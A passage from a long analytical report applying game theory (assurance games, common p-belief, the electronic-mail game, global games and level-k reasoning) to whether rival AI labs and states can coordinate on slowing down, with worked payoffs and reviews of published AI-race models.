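If the lab that restrained gets the last 10%, its payoff against a racing rival becomes 0.8 × 5.30, or 4.24, more than the 3.45 it would get by joining the race. Restraint is then best whatever the rival does, so doubt about the rival cannot change that. The winner's share and the total are the same as before.

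Much smaller shares also make a large difference:

| Loser's share of the new total | L | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|
| Only its original holding | 3.45 | 0.79 |
| 0.5% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1.2% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 4% or more | Below 0 | None needed |

By comparison, a larger prize does little for a lab that expects to keep none of the new gains if it loses. If the total grew a millionfold instead of a thousandfold, the critical belief would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. It cannot fall below about 0.71, because G and L grow together. What the loser keeps therefore matters at least as much as the size of the total.

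The figure of 0.79 depends on assuming that two racing labs end up equal. If instead one of them, chosen at random, wins 90% and the other gains nothing, the critical belief is 0.67. The figure also depends on how bad a disaster is. The disaster assumed so far, a return to the starting share, is mild, and Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible cost of conflict. If a disaster had a value of −5, which on the logarithmic scale means losing over 99% of the starting share, the critical belief would be about 0.51. A worse disaster favours restraint here because a second racer raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 50%.

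The labs may fear losing more than these figures assume. Drexler claims in his article that defences can be stable even when one party has far more resources than another, so the winner's wealth need not threaten the loser. He leaves the full argument for elsewhere and says the question needs more investigation. If he is right, a lab could come second and still be far better off than it is today. But a lab that expected the winner to use its lead against it would value losing at less than its starting share. If it valued losing at −5 and a disaster still only returned it to the start, its critical belief would be 0.89.

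## The case that almost common knowledge can be enough

A lab with a critical belief of 0.6, or even 0.89, will cooperate if it is at least that confident that its rival will too. In the electronic-mail game it never becomes that confident, although every message adds a layer of knowledge. In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet worked out what kind of knowledge would be enough. They kept the endless chain of common knowledge but required players to be only fairly sure at each link instead of certain. How sure a player must be depends on the payoffs.

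### Fairly sure at every layer

Two labs p-believe a fact, such as that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each of them, if each gives it a probability of at least p. The fact is common p-belief if they p-believe it, p-believe that they both p-believe it, and so on without end. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) shows how to check this endless list in one step. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, each lab gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has happened and both labs p-believe the fact whenever that event happens.

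Suppose the mediator from the previous section, who writes to both labs only in the good state, sends letters that each have an independent 10% chance of getting lost. When both letters arrive, each lab is certain that the state is good and gives a 90% probability to the other's letter having arrived. The event that both letters arrive is therefore 0.9-evident, and when it happens the good state is common 0.9-belief, even though neither lab knows that the other knows the state is good.

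By the theorem, if mutual restraint is p-dominant when the payoffs are known, then any game that adds uncertainty about the payoffs has an equilibrium in which both labs restrain whenever those payoffs are common p-belief. Morris and Shin give a short proof in their survey of global games. They first require each lab to restrain whenever it p-believes that the payoffs are common p-belief, and let the labs choose freely otherwise. They then remove the requirement. A lab that was under it assigns a probability of at least p to its rival's restraint, which is enough to make restraint the better choice, so it still restrains.

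Every strict equilibrium is p-dominant for some p below 1, so no strict equilibrium of a finite game needs full common knowledge. But Morris and Shin (1996) explain in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that players who must each want to do their part do need common p-belief to approximate the outcome they would reach under common knowledge. Like Kajii and Morris's result, the theorem guarantees only that the cooperative equilibrium exists.

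### Why confirmations stay below one half

*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama 2015) applies these ideas to the electronic-mail game. Each player in that game thinks it slightly more likely than not that its last message was lost, and gives a probability of (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) that it arrived. Take the event that both screens show at least n. If B's screen shows at least n, B is certain that A's does too. But if A's screen shows exactly n, A gives the event a probability of only (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is 0.497 when one message in a hundred is lost. At that rate, the event is p-evident only for p up to 0.497.

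No other event does better, because any event that excludes the bad state has a lowest point, and the player there thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other player is just outside the event. This limit is the same whether the screens show 1 or 1,000, so more messages add layers of knowledge without strengthening the common belief. After a thousand messages each, the players have nearly two thousand layers of knowledge but only common 0.497-belief, while the labs with letters have common 0.9-belief with one layer.

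Restraint is possible in the electronic-mail game if the critical belief is no higher than this limit:

L/(L + G) ≤ (1 − ε)/(2 − ε).

Multiplying out gives L(2 − ε) ≤ (1 − ε)(L + G), and taking L(1 − ε) from both sides leaves

L ≤ (1 − ε)G.

This is the condition that the previous section reached by asking what A should do after its first unanswered message.

The global game has nearly the same limit. Morris and Shin show that, for any p above one half, the labs never have common p-belief that the gain is above any given level, because a lab whose estimate is exactly at that level thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be below it as above. Common p-belief requires infinitely many layers of belief, but if the errors are small enough, the labs can p-believe that the gain is comfortably positive, p-believe that they both p-believe it, and so on for any finite number of layers and any p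 below 1.

### Repairing the exchange

In their 1996 paper, Morris and Shin concluded that the electronic-mail result looked like "an artifact of an artificial and foolish communication system". In the earlier exchange, A's computer sends a single message and B's can't reply. Once that message arrives, the good state is common (1 − ε)-belief, here common 0.99-belief, which is enough for restraint even when G is 4. Because B's computer can't reply, A learns nothing from silence and A's doubt stays at 1%.

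The same reasoning applies to any exchange that stops at a known number of messages. Racing spreads up from the bad state as before, but it can't reach a player who has sent the last message allowed, because that player isn't waiting for anything. So the labs can restrain if the exchange runs its full course. They race if it breaks off earlier, except that whoever sent the last message restrains alone if that message goes astray. With G at 4, L at 6 and ε at 0.01, the best that the labs can do in the good state is:

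| Most messages allowed | Chance that both restrain | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 |
| 2 | 98% | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 97% | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| 10 | 90% | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.46 | 1.44 |
| No limit | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Rubinstein found that one or two messages are best. As the table shows, whoever sends the last message risks restraining alone, so A prefers two messages and B prefers one. Each further message adds another chance for the exchange to break off.

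Labs could also bind themselves before the exchange starts. Morris and Shin point out that the paradox arises only when players can't commit in advance and their interests differ. Suppose A promises to restrain in every good state and B promises to restrain if it gets at least one message. The plan is worth 3.90 to A on average, so A would agree to it. But in about 2% of good states A gets no reply, and it then expects to lose 1.03 by keeping its promise. If the promise is binding, A restrains anyway, though its doubt is just as large.

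If a lone racer suffers too, the critical belief falls, even though the labs' doubt is unchanged. If a lab that races while its rival restrains also loses 6, perhaps because its racing causes an accident that harms both, G is 4 − (−6), or 10, and the critical belief falls from 0.6 to 0.375. After an unanswered message, A expects to lose 1.03 by restraining and 2.98 by racing, so it restrains. A loss shared in this way keeps the critical belief below one half however large L is, so if few enough messages go astray, the critical belief is also below the ceiling on the labs' common belief. This works only if the racer is really as badly off as its victim, and a lab that expected to win wouldn't believe that.

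The mediator's letters in *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* change the players' doubt more fundamentally. Neither player waits for the other. Each doubts only whether a single letter reached its rival, so neither has to wonder whether an answer to an answer arrived.

Seeing what the rival has observed can also help. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) adds a second signal that gives players this information, and finds that they can again coordinate on more than one outcome if they see each other's signals very precisely. For example, suppose A hears nothing back, but an informant who is right 90% of the time reports that B received the message. A's confidence that B received it rises from 49.7% to about 90%. B, knowing that A has such an informant, can show restraint after one message.

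Uncertain delivery times can prevent common knowledge even when every message arrives, and they can also stop the labs from ever holding back. Suppose a message from A reaches B either at once or a day later, with equal probability, and the labs have no shared calendar. Each lab gains 4 for every day that both hold back and loses 6 for every day that it holds back alone. If B plans to start holding back y days after receiving the message, A knows that B will start either y or y + 1 days after A sent it. Holding back during the day between would lose A 1 on average, so A waits until y + 1 days after sending. By the same reasoning, B waits as many days after receiving the message as A waits after sending it. No pair of plans satisfies both conditions, so Morris and Shin find that neither lab ever starts.

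### Messages that people choose to send

Unlike the computers in Rubinstein's game, real labs don't reply to messages automatically. De Jaegher's *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (2007) starts from a version by the economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, in which players choose whether to send each message and whether to look out for one. Doing either slightly lowers their payoff, so the exchange eventually stops. The most efficient equilibria need either one message or one message and one confirmation. But wasteful equilibria, in which each player demands many more messages because the other does, are also possible.

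De Jaegher then lets players confirm messages they never received. Suppose two labs usually insist on five messages, and lab A gets a confirmation of a message that it didn't send. Lab B would have had no reason to spend money on this confirmation if it meant to race, so A should take it as an attempt to rescue the deal, and restrain itself. But if false confirmations work, nobody needs to send real ones. By arguments of this kind, the equilibria with confirmations of confirmations fail the standard tests of plausibility. They also don't survive in an evolutionary version of the game.

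This works because a player who stays at home in the game gets 0 whether or not the other turns up, and so gains nothing by luring the other out. An AI lab that plans to race probably gains if its rival slows down. It would be willing to pay to send a false confirmation, so its rival would be right to distrust any confirmation it sent. The result is therefore better evidence about labs that fear only misunderstanding than about labs that fear deception.

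With more than two labs, making more confirmations available can raise the chance of collective action if each lab needs only a few of them before acting. De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, shows that larger groups may settle on equilibria of this kind.

### Remote doubts can also favour restraint

These repairs are all meant to stop racing from spreading, but remote doubts can equally well make restraint spread, even when L exceeds G. In the row of numbered situations described earlier, the two labs' numbers always differ by one, and a lab at 0 restrains whatever its rival does. Suppose labs at 1 or above have the smaller gain, with G at 4 and L at 6, and each pair of numbers is half as common as the one before, so the pair 0 and 1 comes up half the time. Each lab sees only its own number.

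A lab at 1 thinks its rival is twice as likely to be at 0 as at 2. It therefore thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will show restraint, which is more than the 0.6 it needs, so it shows restraint. A lab at 2 thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its rival is at 1, so it does the same, and so on up the row. A lab at 17 knows that both labs have the usual payoffs, knows that its rival knows this, and so on through sixteen layers, and its only reasonable choice is restraint.

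If the lab at 0 would instead race whatever its rival did, a lab at 1 would give at most a one-third probability to its rival's restraint. It would therefore race, and so would a lab at every higher number. A lab at 17 would race even though it has the same payoffs as before and the same sixteen layers of reassuring knowledge.

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that this can happen in any finite game in which, for each action, some conceivable payoffs would make that action dominant. Take any action that is rationalizable for a player with certain beliefs. Then take as many layers of those beliefs as you like. There are other beliefs, almost identical through all those layers, for which that action is the only rationalizable one. With G at 4 and common knowledge of the payoffs, both racing and restraint are rationalizable, so a theorist who is free to choose the remote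 doubts can select either. Carlsson and van Damme's private errors are one such choice. (The theorem can't rescue an action that was never rationalizable. In a prisoner's dilemma, no doubts of this kind make restraint sensible.)

But when G is 4, restraint is harder to spread than racing. For restraint to spread, a lab must give a probability above 0.6 to being paired with the neighbour below it, so each pair has to be less than two thirds as common as the one before. The pair that includes the alarmed lab then comes up more than a third of the time. By Kajii and Morris's bound, if the labs share a prior, no other arrangement could make restraint the only outcome with alarmed labs any rarer than that. Racing spreads if a lab gives its lower neighbour a probability above only 0.4, which allows the reckless lab at 0 to be as rare as you like. When G is 9, restraint is easier to spread than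 racing.

### Which lab is more worried

If remote doubts can select either action, something about the private errors in a global game must make those doubts select the risk-dominant one. Morris and Shin (2007) identified it as the rank belief in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, work they later published with Yildiz. For two labs, a lab's rank belief is the probability it gives to valuing restraint more than its rival does.

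When private errors are small, each lab thinks it is equally likely to be more or less hopeful than the other, whatever its own estimate. Morris and Shin prove that only one outcome survives if these beliefs about rank are the same at every estimate and everyone is certain of this, provided that one action is dominant in remote cases at each end of the range. The result doesn't require anyone to observe a noisy signal. With two labs and even odds, the surviving outcome is the risk-dominant one.

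With L at 6, the dividing line moves away from a gain of 6 when rank beliefs differ from one half. Suppose each lab is 70% sure that it values restraint more than its rival does. A lab at the dividing line then sees only a 30% chance that its rival will restrain, and the line moves up to a gain of 14. If each lab is instead 70% sure that it values restraint less than its rival does, the line moves down to about 2.6, and two labs with a gain of 4 both restrain. In each case at least one lab misjudges its position, but their beliefs decide the outcome. Restraint would therefore require a larger gain in an industry where every lab considers itself the most careful.

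Rank beliefs may also vary with a lab's own estimate. Morris and Shin compare this to a student who knows only her own exam score and wonders how typical it is. If she also knows the class average, a high score tells her that she probably ranks high. Suppose a public forecast puts the gain at 9 and one lab's private estimate is 4, where the forecast and each lab's private estimate have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lab puts the gain at 6.5 and is about 98% sure that its rival's private estimate is higher than its own. Even if every lab with a private estimate below 4 raced, this lab would see only a 2% chance of facing one, so racing couldn't spread to labs with higher estimates. Both restraint and racing can then be equilibria, as they are when the payoffs are common knowledge.

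### Which kind of doubt AI rivals have

People who take the pessimistic models seriously can accept all of these repairs and still object that they address the wrong problem. Two labs can choose how they write to each other, but not what each has learned about the dangers of a race or how its staff read the evidence. Morris and Shin make the same point about economics, where decision-makers often can't control what information they have. They call Carlsson and van Damme's private estimates a "simple and natural" arrangement, and it has the same consequences as the endless exchange of e-mails. A contrived set of remote doubts that favours restraint is less realistic.

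The reply is strong against the electronic-mail repairs, most of which only improve how labs confirm a fact that one of them already knows. It is weaker on whether AI labs' estimates really produce even odds. Morris and Shin report an objection by the economist Christopher Sims that, if nobody can say what the noisy signals are in real life, there is no basis for arguing about how precise they are. Rank beliefs avoid this problem because one can ask people about them. One could ask a lab's leaders whether, if they became more alarmed about racing, they would conclude that their rivals were probably more alarmed too or that they themselves had become unusual. If they would always think themselves about as likely to be more alarmed than their rival as less alarmed, the global game describes them well, and they will race when L exceeds G. If they would think themselves unusual, both outcomes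 remain possible, and a lab can reasonably hold back if it expects its rival to.

The source of the labs' evidence therefore matters. A lab that judges the danger mainly from its own unpublished tests has little to compare its view with, so a natural guess is that its rival is equally likely to be more or less worried than it is. A lab that relies mainly on evidence everyone has seen can tell when its own view is unusual. It also matters whether the labs doubt each other's forecasts or motives, since a lab may learn nothing about its rival's motives from its own.

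The form of the agreement could matter as much as the doubts. The 1989 theorem covers games with finitely many actions, and Morris and Shin show that it fails when players choose from a continuous range. In their example, the two generals have retired and meet every weekend somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They would do best to meet at the bar on dry days and at the restaurant on wet ones. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong one time in a hundred, so the weather is common 0.99-belief. Each wants to be as close as possible to the other. Because the forecast may be wrong, each does best to put his dry-day and wet-day spots 2% closer together than the other's. The only plan both would keep to is to meet at the same spot whatever the weather.

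Two labs could have the same difficulty if they tried to match each other's pace exactly and to slow down by just as much as the danger warranted. An agreement that allowed only two speeds would avoid it, because a lab with small doubts would have no intermediate speed to move to. The example of the generals is extreme, since each general cares only about his position relative to the other's. A lab with its own reasons to slow down as the danger grew would still slow down, though by less than if it were sure that its rival had seen the same danger.

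## Which game AI developers and states are playing

Doubt about a rival can prevent cooperation only in an assurance game, where G and L are both positive. Published models differ on whether an AI race is an assurance game, mostly because they make different assumptions about whom a disaster would harm and what the loser of the race keeps.

### When only relative power counts

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma between two competing economies. Each economy's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. Safety work slows capability growth, so they conclude that both economies cut safety to the minimum.

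If racing adds one unit to an economy's capability, its security rises by 1 whatever the rival does. G is therefore −1 and L is 1, and no belief about the rival could make restraint worthwhile. ψ affects only whether mutual racing leaves both economies worse off than mutual restraint. Mutual racing gives each of them 1 − ψ and mutual restraint gives 0, so on this formula they are in a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1. Catalini and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma for any positive ψ, but that requires counting the harm from unsafe AI, which the formula leaves out.

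They leave it out because they think states fear domination as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a later one. Adding the harm can change the game, depending on how it builds up:

- If each racer inflicts a separate harm h on both economies, G becomes h − 1 and L becomes 1 − h. One is always the negative of the other, so either racing or restraint is best regardless of the rival, and trust never matters.
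- If both economies suffer a harm c whenever at least one of them races, G becomes c − 1 and L stays at 1. For any c above 1 this is an assurance game with a critical belief of 1/c.

Trust matters in the second case because an economy's restraint prevents no harm once its rival is racing.

Developers and states may still race even if they take into account the harm they would suffer in a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts everyone. Players in the model deploy too early because each considers only its own loss, D, when the total loss for two players is 2D.

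### When one racer endangers both

A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a shared harm of the second kind. Two countries, such as the United States and China, each develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that puts less weight on reducing risk. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both suffer a harm c when AGI arrives.

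RAND doesn't estimate these quantities. As an illustration, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25:

| Country's own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6 | 4 − c |
| Race | 8 − c | 6 − c |

L is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 here, and G is c − L, so the critical belief is L/c. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, each needs to be at least 67% sure that its rival will show restraint, and if c is 5, at least 40% sure.

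Raising c never makes restraint the better choice against a racing rival, because one racer already causes the full cost. Abraham and colleagues mention that two racers might be more dangerous than one. If one racer costs each country 3 and two cost each country 4, L falls from 2 to 1 and the critical belief falls from 67% to 50%. If two racers cost each country more than 5, restraint is best whatever the rival does.

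The report concludes that cooperation will require ways for the United States and China to share information, establish common knowledge and verify each other's commitments. The need for common knowledge doesn't follow from its model, in which both countries already know all the payoffs, and it leaves incomplete information to future work. Monderer and Samet's theorem suggests a weaker requirement. If c is 5, there is an equilibrium in which both countries restrain whenever those payoffs are common 0.4-belief.

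RAND also considers countries that choose a pace in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and if a country breaks a truce, its rival accelerates permanently from the next round. Cheating then brings an advantage only if AGI arrives in the same round. If there are no profits along the way, the truce therefore holds when c is above 0.2, instead of 2. This requires each country to notice within a round that the other has cheated.

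If the countries must instead choose one pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, small profits before then can make cooperation fail. Suppose c is 3, so G is 1, and accelerating alone earns an extra 0.2 in each round before AGI. Over an average of nine such rounds, the extra profit is 1.8, which exceeds G, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

### Four worlds

In RAND's model, a disaster harms every racer equally, and restraint is never the best response to a rival that races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the danger depend on who wins. In its model, two states decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all economically relevant work. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if control of the AI is lost.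 The probability of this is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

The states may be in any of four worlds, depending on C and on how far ahead the leading state is. Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, so the states are in an assurance game. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

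The model also has a parameter σ, which Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. In the formula it determines how reliably a faster state wins, and a smaller σ makes speed more decisive. For two equally capable states, their payoffs give these critical beliefs:

| Cost of losing control, C | Loser gets 0, σ = 0.1 | Loser gets 0.3, σ = 0.1 | Loser gets 0, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race regardless | 85% | 70% |
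| 2 | 79% | 42% | 6% |
| 3 | 48% | 23% | Pause regardless |
| 5 | 20% | 5% | Pause regardless |
| 9 | Pause regardless | Pause regardless | Pause regardless |

In the first column, the states are in an assurance game if C is between 1.59 and 8.86. When C is 2, letting the loser keep 0.3 of the value of winning nearly halves the critical belief, for the same reason that the loser's share mattered so much in Drexler's example. Making speed less decisive has an even larger effect.

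A modest lead can prevent cooperation. Suppose C is 3 and one state is ahead by 0.1, which is two thirds of the boost that racing gives over a pausing rival. For pausing to be worthwhile, the leader needs to be 17% sure that its rival will pause, but the laggard needs to be 86% sure. These thresholds add up to slightly more than 100%, so racing is risk dominant, whereas restraint is risk dominant when the states are level.

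Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing expert statements, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of AI safety institutes. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The evidence suggests that perceived C is rising, but it can't show whether C is 1 or 3. For example, a poll finding that most Americans think AI poses risks to humanity doesn't establish whether their government considers losing control three times as bad as a safe win is good.

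In this model, both states know the payoffs but are unsure who will win. Roussel and colleagues list different beliefs about C as an extension for future work.

### Firms that watch each other

Companies in a race can change speed when they see what a rival is doing, and this can make L very small. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that continuously choose their speeds while a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its rate rises or stays the same as the firm moves further past the threshold. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

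The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual risk. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. If strategies depend only on the current position, the equilibria are:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't keep pace with safety indefinitely.
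- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The band between them is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because a rival's progress hurts a firm. Inside the band, two evenly matched firms at the threshold both prefer pacing but may still race.

In the paper's example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is at the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the rival catches up and then either paces or keeps racing. Measured against its initial profit, the leader gets 0.370 if the rival paces, 0.340 if the rival keeps racing (after which the leader races too) and 0.345 if the leader never slows down. By slowing down, the leader therefore loses about 0.005 (L) if the rival races and gains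 about 0.025 (G) if it paces. The critical belief, the probability of pacing above which the leader does better by slowing down, is 17%. A leader that can see whether its rival is racing loses little by testing the rival's intentions.

A firm that is further ahead gives up more in the test. The same calculation gives a critical belief of 48% for a lead of 0.2. With a lead of 0.3, the leader does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival would pace after catching up.

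The firms know each other's payoffs throughout, but in the last part of the paper they can't see each other's newest models until deployment. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, pacing survives as long as a firm can't secretly build a lead that would raise its profit by more than about 84%. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 9%, so a small hidden lead would be enough to end cooperation.

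Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also study doubt about the rival's rationality in *Racing to Ruin*. Each firm can stop permanently, but its rival might be irrational and might never stop. With low trust in the rival's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

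This is the closest of these models to the report's problem, because a firm may race only out of distrust. Better monitoring makes it easier for a firm to respond when a rival stops, but it also makes it more tempting to wait for the rival to stop first, so the difficulty remains.

The response may come too late if one breakthrough decides everything. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an argument that, unlike with nuclear weapons, a country could not retaliate if its rival built AGI in secret and kept it under control. If so, the loss from misplaced trust is the large L of a single choice, not the tiny loss in the pacing example.

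### When it helps to know how far ahead a rival is

Better information about a rival's capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which states know nobody's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. Each state must trade safety against speed, and a disaster affects all of them.

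*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary 2022 draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how knowledge of each other's capabilities affects the risks that rivals take. Two states that learn their capabilities are close have a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while two that learn they are far apart have less reason to, because doing so is unlikely to change who wins. If capabilities are secret, neither state finds out when the gap is large, so both keep taking some risk.

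Whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the extreme case, the better performer always wins. If a loser then gets only a tenth of the value of winning, a state known to be 0.1 ahead accepts an 89% risk of disaster, but one known to be 0.9 ahead accepts none. The draft's simulation uses the same value for losing and assumes a wide spread of capabilities. In that simulation, public knowledge is more dangerous only when a decisiveness parameter, m, is above about 6. Below that, the reassurance to states that are far apart outweighs the danger between close rivals.

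The parameter m is the inverse of σ in the formula that Roussel and colleagues use. Their σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10, where publicity is harmful in the simulation, and their σ of 0.2 corresponds to an m of 5, where it helps. The comparison is rough because the models have different payoffs and choices.

The safest case in the draft is the one in which states don't even know their own capabilities. AI labs could hardly adopt this ignorance as a policy, because they can test their models. Ignorance about a rival can also encourage risk, as the draft's historical example shows. The draft attributes the American decision to continue developing the atomic bomb, despite fears that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress.

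In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states are uncertain about each other's capabilities, not about each other's preferences or estimates of the danger. When capabilities are public, the model in their draft has exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies, so the states don't face a choice between a good equilibrium and a bad one. Publishing a capability score could therefore increase the danger, even though publishing an estimate of the harm from racing might help rivals coordinate. When firms can respond to what they see, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, showing capabilities helps because nobody can build up a secret lead.

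### A global game of AI is still an inference

No published model of an AI race appears to be a global game. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) includes private information about payoffs, but only one state has it. That state knows whether it would use a decisive advantage in AI to violate the other's sovereignty. The step-by-step spread of fear that Baliga and Sjöström found requires doubt on both sides.

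Applying global games to AI rivals is therefore an inference from general theory. Two of the models above would need only a small change. In RAND's model, each country would estimate c privately, with a small error. With L at 2, a country races whatever it expects its rival to do if c is below 2. Doubt about the rival's estimate would lead countries to race at higher values too, up to c = 4, where G equals L. Private estimates would double the harm needed for cooperation. In general, one country's racing would have to harm each country by more than twice what a country expects to gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting that harm.

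Above 4, both countries can restrain, but they can also both race, because in this model no cost makes restraint best against a racer. The four-world model does have such costs. If each state estimates C with a small private error, the theorem implies that both race below the point where G equals L and restrain above it. For level states, that point is a C of 2.92 in the table's first column, 1.74 in its second and 1.21 in its third. In the first column, private doubt would make cooperation impossible between 1.59 and 2.92, but it would also rule out racing between 2.92 and 8.86, where both outcomes are equilibria if the states know C exactly.

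These thresholds are for two players. A single racer is enough to cause the harm RAND describes, and agreements to prevent that kind of harm become much harder to sustain as more labs join. The thresholds also assume that rivals doubt the size of a common danger. If they doubt each other's ambitions instead, a large harm may not be enough to make them cooperate, as Baliga and Sjöström showed.

### What one would have to measure

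The most direct measurement is to ask the people who decide whether they would slow down if they were certain that their rivals had, and whether they would if they were certain that their rivals hadn't. Those who answer no to the first question are in a prisoner's dilemma or simply prefer to race. Those who answer yes to both would slow down whatever they believed about their rivals. Those who answer yes only to the first could say how sure they would need to be that their rivals had slowed down, which is their critical belief. If two labs' critical beliefs add up to less than 100%, restraint is risk dominant.

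The answers would need to be confidential, and even then leaders might misjudge themselves. The statements that company heads made in September 2026 mostly address the first question, and a company that meant to race could have said the same. One could check the answers against estimates of the payoffs:

- **The advantage from racing.** Records of past releases could show how much time extra safety work costs and how often a lab that takes longer loses its place. This would give a rough value for RAND's x, and for σ.
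- **The value of coming second.** For companies, this means the revenue and investment that the second and third labs keep after a rival's breakthrough. For states, it means whether a lead in AI would let one coerce the other. If the second to arrive did better than the first, for example by adopting the winner's technology, L in RAND's model would be negative.
- **The harm from racing, and how it grows.** Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. They would also need to know how much a slowdown reduces the risk if only one side slows down. The difference between the danger from one racer and the danger from two can decide whether trust matters at all.
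- **The time it takes to notice.** Outsiders could compare the date when a lab finishes a model internally with the date when its rivals learn what the model can do. A long gap makes secret racing more profitable and L larger.

The global-game thresholds are a good guide only if labs can't tell when their own estimates are unusual. To test whether they can, several labs could each estimate the danger of the same system and guess the others' estimates before seeing them.

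## How many steps of doubt people and AI systems reason through

Even in an assurance game with L above G, remote doubts make two labs race only if the labs follow the chain of reasoning or act as if they had. In the electronic-mail game, the argument for racing when the screen shows 17 takes 34 steps. Rubinstein suspected that people don't reason by mathematical induction. If he was right, the outcome depends on how many steps each lab reasons through and how many it expects its rival to reason through.

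### Players who stop after a few steps

Economists describe such players with levels. A level-0 player doesn't think about its rival and acts in whatever way the theorist assumes. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player. A level-2 player thinks its rival is at level 0 or 1, and so on, so no player believes its rival reasons as deeply as it does. Strzalecki (2014) applied this idea to the electronic-mail game in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*.

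Suppose a level-0 lab always restrains, G is 4, L is 6 and one message in a hundred gets lost. A level-1 lab races if its screen shows 0, because the state is certainly or almost certainly bad, and restrains otherwise.

Suppose lab A's screen shows 1 and A is certain that lab B is at level 1. B will take one step of the argument and stop, so it will race only if its own screen shows 0. A is still only 49.75% sure that B will restrain and needs to be 60% sure, so it races. If A's screen showed 2, A would restrain, because B's screen would show at least 1.

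If every lab thinks that its rival is exactly one level below it, racing spreads as follows:

| Level | Lab A races if its screen shows | Lab B races if its screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 34 | 0 to 17 | 0 to 16 |

Strzalecki proves that if level-0 labs always restrain, labs never race at higher numbers than these, whatever they believe about each other's levels. A lab with a 17 on its screen therefore races only if it can reason through at least 34 steps. But a lab at level 100 might still race at 50, so in the worst case no single number of messages is enough to make every lab restrain.

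A lab that is less sure of its rival's level does better. If A has a 1 on its screen and thinks there is a 21% chance that B is at level 0, it can count on B's restraint in that case whatever B's screen shows. Its confidence rises to

0.4975 + 0.21 × 0.5025 ≈ 0.603,

which is just enough. In general, a lab that can't tell which side of the rival's cut-off the rival is on races only if it thinks the rival is more than about 80% likely to have that cut-off.

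Strzalecki's main theorem shows that there is an equilibrium in which labs of every level restrain after some finite number of messages, as long as labs at higher levels don't become ever more convinced that their rival is exactly one level below them. This condition holds in models where each player spreads its belief over all the lower levels in fixed proportions, but not in the model behind the table.

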